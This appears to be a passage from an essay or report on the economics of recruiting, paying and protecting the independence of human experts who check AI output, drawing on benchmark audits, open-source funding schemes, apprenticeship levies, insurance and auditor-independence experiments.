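Status has already attracted many experts to one kind of work on AI, contributing test questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing AI models, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.

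Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The organisers also offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most accepted questions won no money, though their contributors may have hoped for some. Co-authorship can also help a researcher's career, so contributing a question isn't evidence of a status motive alone.

The rewards went to people whose questions the leading AI models answered incorrectly, and a question can meet that test as easily by having a wrong official answer as by being hard. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and AI correctly answers 80 percent of the other 950. The 190 it gets wrong are accepted along with all 50 faulty questions, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 percent.

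Experts then had to remove the faulty questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees read the submissions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. Later, the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to audit a sample of questions by solving them in full. The paper lists these students as working at Scale AI, so they were probably paid.

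After two rounds of auditing and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers. The research organisation FutureHouse had claimed that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues reviewed a sample from biology, chemistry and health and estimated disagreement at about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove an answer is wrong, because a second reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that settled the matter.

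In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some revisions dealt with wording or notation, so not all the revised questions had wrong answers. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, which suggests that the original test had penalised them for some of the experts' mistakes. The team lacked the specialists needed for many of the unsettled questions, and labelled each one with the expertise it required.

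The research organisation Epoch AI paid contributors to FrontierMath, its collection of mathematics problems, but a 2026 review addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The two tests were reviewed for different things, so comparing their results can't show whether people make fewer mistakes when they work for money or for recognition. Both projects recruited experts who could write very hard questions, but the questions needed a lot of further checking.

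### Honouring overseers

A government or professional body could give its best AI overseers titles, prizes or reviewer awards. The simplest scheme would honour people who find serious errors, but it would miss most good checkers. A volunteer who comes across a serious error only once every four years, as in the earlier example, would usually have nothing to show a prize committee, even if she checked flawlessly.

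Planted errors would help, because organisers could honour people who caught most of them without raising many false alarms. They would need to keep changing the kinds of errors, or ambitious overseers would learn to spot the planted ones.

Organisers could also ask other experts to judge the quality of each overseer's work, but this takes time. Rereading ten checks by each of 10,000 volunteers, at 30 minutes a check, would take 50,000 hours, as much as the country spends on checking in two weeks. Counting completed checks instead would reward quantity regardless of quality. Publons, the company that records reviewers' work, has given awards on this basis to the researchers with the most reviews in their fields.

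Even a well-designed prize arrives years too late to pay for training. A twenty-year-old who wants to become a welfare lawyer has to cover rent long before a possible medal at 45. Adding prize money helps only if the sum is large. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam was enough to attract attention, but it would fund only two people for ten years of training at $25,000 a year each.

Many local honours can coexist, which is the best reply to the worry about scarcity. A prize for inspecting dams keeps its value even if welfare lawyers have one too. Separate awards for newcomers and veterans would also give more people a realistic chance of winning. A country with 200 fields could honour one overseer in each field every year, and in a field of 20 experts each award would still single out one person in 20.

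Local honours could work well where a field already has a lively community. In a field of only 20 experts, though, the judges would probably be the candidates' friends, and an annual award that never went to the same person twice would reach everyone within 20 years. Local honours are also weakest in the fields that most need recruits. If drainage regulation had only three experts left, for example, only two people besides the winner of a prize could tell whether she deserved it.

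## Paying for expert overseers directly

If a field has too few volunteers and no experts left to honour, a government may have to pay for its overseers. It could pay for each check, pay salaries, pay people while they learn the field, or pay former practitioners to keep up their skills. Each kind of payment addresses a different shortage, so a government could spend a lot on the wrong kind without getting more oversight.

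### Fees, salaries, training and reserves

Paying a fee for each check buys hours from people who are already experts. This suits fields where there is too little work to keep anyone busy all year. The ERROR project at the University of Bern, which began in 2024, pays specialists to look for mistakes in influential scientific papers. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding serious errors. Authors who let ERROR examine their work get 250 francs, and another 250 if it holds up well. The project started with 250,000 francs and planned to cover about 100 papers.

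ERROR pays its reviewers even if they find nothing, so they have less reason to invent errors than people who depend on bounties for income. But authors must agree to the review, and authors with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to agree.

A salary is better when too few people are willing to do dull work. An employer can give a salaried overseer a random sample of outputs, including ones no volunteer would choose, and the overseer can keep up with her field during paid hours.

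Fees and salaries for overseers don't help young people who haven't learned the field yet. Paying them while they learn addresses the shortage of new experts, though the benefit arrives years later and some trainees will leave. Where experts still exist but no longer practise, paying them to maintain their skills helps. Airlines already do something similar when they send pilots back to the simulator to rehearse emergencies.

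### Testers, public records and simulators

Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should fund the parts of verification that markets neglect. They propose subsidising a corps of independent testers, who would continually attack and evaluate widely used AI systems and publish what they found. They hope the testers would find dangerous failures before criminals did, but admit that this might not work. They also want governments to give universities the computing power to do such research.

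The testers would need something to test against, so Catalini and colleagues propose public datasets, registers of how AI decisions turned out, and a common format for reporting incidents. If a hospital discovers that an AI system misreads a certain kind of scan, every other hospital using the system should know, but the company that holds the records may prefer to keep them private for commercial advantage.

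Software already has a public record of this kind in the CVE catalogue, which gives each known vulnerability a number. The catalogue gained 88,601 entries from the start of 2026 to 29 October, 125 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. It depends on funding from the American government, which came within a day of running out in April 2025.

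The proposed reserve relies on what Catalini and colleagues call flight simulators for work. Governments already subsidise simulated practice in aviation, medicine and defence, and the three economists would extend these subsidies to fields such as cybersecurity, infrastructure and finance. Experts would practise on simulated crises so that they could still audit AI systems in a real one.

Whether a reserve can be cheap depends on how much people learn in the simulator. Suppose an engineer who used to work 250 days a year now spends 20 days a year in a simulator. In the equation for experience that Catalini and colleagues use, an hour of simulation never counts for more than an hour of work. With a decay rate of 10 percent a year, her 200 days of training over ten years would make little difference. She would have at most 42 percent of her experience left, compared with 37 percent if she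 hadn't practised at all.

But the same paper predicts that AI-built simulators will be far more efficient than learning on the job, which the equation doesn't account for. If one day of concentrated disasters taught her as much as five ordinary days, she would keep 62 percent after ten years and 40 percent in the long run. So the case for a part-time reserve depends on an untested claim about how efficient simulators are.

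Newcomers need teachers as well as simulators. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a Californian state senator's town hall, recommends supervised apprenticeships in verification. An apprentice could check AI work alongside an expert and compare verdicts. This would replace some of the teaching that junior jobs used to provide as a by-product, but the employer would no longer get a junior's useful work in return.

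### Making employers pay for training

Brookings describes the loss of junior jobs as a coordination failure that no single firm can fix. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 more than her work is worth during training, and afterwards produces an extra $150,000 for whoever employs her. The industry gains from training her. But if there's a 50 percent chance that a rival will hire her away, the firm expects only $75,000 back, so it doesn't train her.

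A levy can change this. If every firm paid into a fund that gave employers $40,000 per trainee, the firm's cost would fall to $60,000 and training her would be worthwhile. Rivals that trained nobody would help pay for the experts they hired.

Britain has had an apprenticeship levy since 2017. Employers with a pay bill above £3 million pay 0.5 percent and can spend the money on apprenticeships. In England, apprenticeship starts fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy to about 376,000 in the year after. Other rules changed too, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall. But many employers used the money to train existing staff, including managers. A levy meant to produce new overseers would have to reserve the money for newcomers.

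Another problem with taxing payrolls is that a firm that replaces half its staff with AI halves its levy, even though it has done more than most to reduce the practice that junior staff get. A levy on AI spending would avoid this, but firms that check their AI's work carefully would pay it too.

Employers could instead make trainees promise to stay for several years. This would protect the firm's investment, but an overseer who can't leave is in a weak position to tell her employer that its AI system is unsafe.

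### Making firms and insurers buy checks

Liability rules affect the demand for checking. Catalini and colleagues propose requiring companies that deploy highly autonomous AI to hold insurance or set aside capital in proportion to the harm it could do. A careless firm would then face a higher premium long before a court ordered it to pay damages.

Insurers might employ many of the overseers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. An AI insurer could have the same incentive. If it covered 1,000 systems, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 million claim, it would expect to pay out $100 million a year. Inspections at $30,000 per system would cost $30 million, and if they halved the risk, expected claims would fall by $50 million.

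But an insurer can't set a premium without knowing how often such systems fail. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and auditable records of what AI systems did. They accept that private insurers may not be able to cover the largest risks from very capable systems.

Insurance also does little about harm that never leads to a claim. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may never learn that an AI system misread the regulation, and so may never sue. Public money would be most useful for checking AI systems whose errors harm people who are scattered or don't know they are victims.

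Catalini and colleagues also suggest legal protection for firms that make their systems easier to oversee, for example by commissioning independent audits. This could backfire if firms could get the protection by buying a certificate from a lenient auditor.

### What maintenance funds have bought

Open-source software offers some evidence on what happens when public money pays people to maintain shared work. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022. Its contracts start at €50,000 and last six months to two years. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Building a Method*, puts the total so far at €39 million for more than 110 projects, or about €350,000 each.

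*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) estimates the effect of funding on four projects, including curl. It compares each project with a weighted mix of unfunded projects whose activity had followed a similar path before the funding began. The estimated effect is the difference in activity between the funded project and the mix after that point.

Funded projects had about 144 percent more commits, or saved changes to the code, than they otherwise would have, according to Help Net Security's *What public money does to open-source projects* (2026). They also accepted more proposed changes. But the numbers of contributors, releases and closed issues didn't rise measurably. The money seems to have led existing contributors to do more work.

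The study covers only 12 code repositories, its margins of error are wide, and its author works for the agency. Its measures are also ambiguous. New issues more than doubled, which could mean more people were paying attention or more work was piling up. The average for closed issues was flat, but that doesn't mean every project neglected its backlog, since curl's contract paid for work on 122 known bugs. Still, the result is plausible, because two years of funding can free a maintainer's time but is unlikely to produce another maintainer.

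The agency also pays some maintainers directly. Its fellowship supported six people in 2025 and 14 in 2026. One of them, hugovk, managed the release of a new version of the programming language Python. He writes in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship* that the paid time let him deal with last-minute problems without rushing, help train the next release manager and promote two people to sort incoming reports. This is one enthusiastic recipient's account, but it suggests that a salary can also pay for some teaching if the job leaves time for it.

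These schemes are small compared with the need. In a 2024 survey of over 500 maintainers, one in three received no pay and another 30 percent earned too little to live on, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter v5* (2026) calls for a European fund of at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. The German agency is running a pilot and asking developers which projects need help through its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*.

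Companies have also contributed. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from seven donors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, told IT Brew (*Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech*, 2026) that the 500 most-used projects could use help and usually have between one and five developers each. Split equally among those projects, the donation would be $25,000 each, enough to pay an engineer for only a short time.

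Part of the answer is to share engineers between projects. Alpha-Omega, which manages some of the donated money, had already placed security experts in open-source communities, and in May 2026 it started a dedicated programme for this. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* explains that the engineers confirm vulnerabilities before passing them on and help to write fixes. This spares maintainers from reading every dubious report themselves, the work that nearly overwhelmed curl's team. But the engineers aren't auditors and can't force a project to change anything.

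Germany has also tried paying for results. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure* describes a scheme in seven projects that rewards people for fixing bugs as well as finding them. This is a sensible change from bounties like curl's, which paid only for reports.

### The experts who correct AI for a living

AI companies already hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write difficult questions, grade a model's answers and correct its mistakes. Mercor, an American firm that recruits such people, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That suggests roughly 120,000 hours of work a week, nearly five times what the staffing example needs.

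Companies do pay experts to check AI, so mastery can still earn money, at least for now. But most of this work improves future models. A lawyer who grades practice answers doesn't decide whether a welfare office should act on a particular analysis, and she can't stop the company from releasing the model.

The work is also insecure. Graders are usually contractors without guaranteed hours, and a project can end overnight. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project that paid thousands of generalists $21 an hour, then offered them similar work at $16. Specialists earn much more, but a student can't plan ten years of study around a few months of well-paid grading.

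The grading may also reduce the demand for graders, because of the "Codifier's Curse". Catalini and colleagues represent the curse in an equation for the knowledge that machines can draw on:

growth of codified knowledge = research + capture rate × hours of expert judgement

The capture rate is how much of an expert's judgement is recorded in a form that machines can learn from. A pension lawyer may earn a high fee for correcting an AI system's reading of an obscure rule, because the case is unusual. Her knowledge of that case loses its value once her correction is in the training data.

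A lawyer may sell her corrections to an AI company even if she foresees that this will reduce her future earnings. Suppose the company offers $50,000 for a set of corrections that thousands of lawyers could provide, and each lawyer will lose $100,000 in future earnings once AI has learned them. If someone else is certain to sell, she will lose the $100,000 whatever she does, so she might as well take the $50,000.

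This reasoning is weaker in very small fields. If only five people understand a type of dam, each knows that her refusal matters, and the five could agree on a higher price or a share of the later profits. The curse should therefore be most severe in large professions, where losing some members also does the least harm.

How fast the curse works is unclear, because Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the capture rate. If new kinds of error appear as quickly as AI learns to avoid the old ones, experts keep their value by moving on to the new errors, though each has to keep learning to do so.

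Publicly funded overseers would still face the curse. If they publish every error they find, as the proposal for public records requires, developers can train on the results. This helps people who use the next model, but it makes the published errors useless as a test, since a model may have memorised them. A public body could publish most findings and keep some secret for testing. It could also charge developers for early access to the findings it publishes and spend the money on trainees.

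### Whose money leaves a checker free to object

Whoever pays an overseer could stop paying her, so it matters what the funder would prefer not to hear.

| Funder | Why it wants errors found | Why it might prefer silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Errors damage sales and lead to lawsuits | A bad result can delay a product |
| Customers | They suffer from many of the errors | They may have to admit past mistakes |
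| Insurers | Errors lead to claims | They lose nothing from harm that nobody claims for |
| Governments | Errors harm citizens | They use AI themselves and may want a national company to succeed |
| Foundations | Finding errors may be their mission | Their donors may have money in AI companies |

Governments and foundations look like the funders most independent of AI companies, but government budgets change with elections, and grants end. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relies on donations and doesn't charge developers for its evaluations. It still needs the developers' permission to test a model before release, and it has accepted free access and computing credits from them.

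The best evidence on how to protect auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

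The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than the quality of a legal analysis. But the experiment suggests that AI developers could pay for audits without controlling them if they put the money into a common fund and someone else chose the auditor.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month both joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that includes outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Embedded evaluators can see far more than people who test the public product, but they are much less useful if the company can choose them, restrict what they publish or dismiss them.

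### What 1,000 overseers would cost

In the staffing example, 1,000 experts each check AI work for 25 hours a week. Aczel and colleagues, who estimated the value of unpaid peer review, put American reviewers' time at $69.25 an hour. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about $144,000 a year, somewhat more than the median American air traffic controller earned in 2022. The figures in the table include another 40 percent for pensions, insurance and other employment costs.

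If overseers stay for 20 years, 50 new ones must qualify each year. The table is based on the assumptions that training takes five years, trainees receive half the full salary, and one expert teaches five trainees full time.

| | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 1,000 | $202 million |
| Trainees | 250 | $25 million |
| Teachers | 50 | $10 million |
| Total | 1,300 | $237 million |

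This comes to about $91 per check, or less than $5 for each of the 52 million consequential outputs a year. The total is less than half of what Mercor alone was paying its experts at the rate it announced in 2025. If half the trainees dropped out near the end, or overseers stayed for only ten years, the training costs would double and the total would rise to about $272 million.

A reserve would be much cheaper. Paying 2,000 former practitioners the same hourly wage for 20 eight-hour days a year would cost about $22 million, not counting the simulators.

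The cost depends far more on the purpose of the checks than on salaries. If AI output grew tenfold and experts still checked 5 percent of it, the country would need 10,000 overseers and about $2.4 billion a year. If the checks were only meant to track common errors in 20 fields, about 1,200 overseers would be enough, however much AI produced. A rich country could afford even the $2.4 billion, so money looks like a smaller obstacle than the pessimistic argument implies.

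Time may be a bigger obstacle. A government can hire 1,000 experts quickly only while that many exist. If it waits until a field has nearly died out, it will have to find teachers before it can train anyone, and the first graduates will have nobody more experienced to consult. Paying for a few more trainees than seem necessary today would guard against this at low cost.

### Whether pay makes oversight an ordinary job again

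Paying overseers directly may seem to avoid the original question. If taxpayers have to fund 1,300 salaries, then interest, status and civic duty haven't supplied the overseers. The government has created another job market and is its main customer, and people will train for the pay as they always have.

This is right about the numbers, but it is also a reason to worry about how long the jobs would last. A firm that depends on good accounts will notice if its accountants leave, but voters can't easily see the errors that overseers prevent. heise online's *Budget 2025* reports that a committee of the German parliament voted to add almost €3.4 million to the €15 million first planned for the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2025. The coalition behind the vote collapsed in November 2024, before parliament had passed the budget. A student considering spending ten years on dam safety would want more secure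 funding.

But a salary doesn't have to be the reason someone does a job well. Weber's politician could live both for politics and off it, and software maintainers can do the same with their work. hugovk, who was paid to work on Python, says the fellowship also gave him more free time, and he spent some of it organising two local meetups. Kroah-Hartman, whom the Linux Foundation employs, told IT Brew that open-source developers feel responsible for their work because everyone can see it. Pay lets them spend their days on the work, and interest and pride probably affect how carefully they do it.

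Motives also affect what a government has to pay. If people who love a field would accept 20 percent less than the going rate, the 1,000 overseers would cost about $40 million a year less. Relying on that discount would be risky, because people with other sources of money are the most able to accept it. A country that underpaid its overseers could end up recruiting them, much like its magistrates, mostly from people who can afford to serve.
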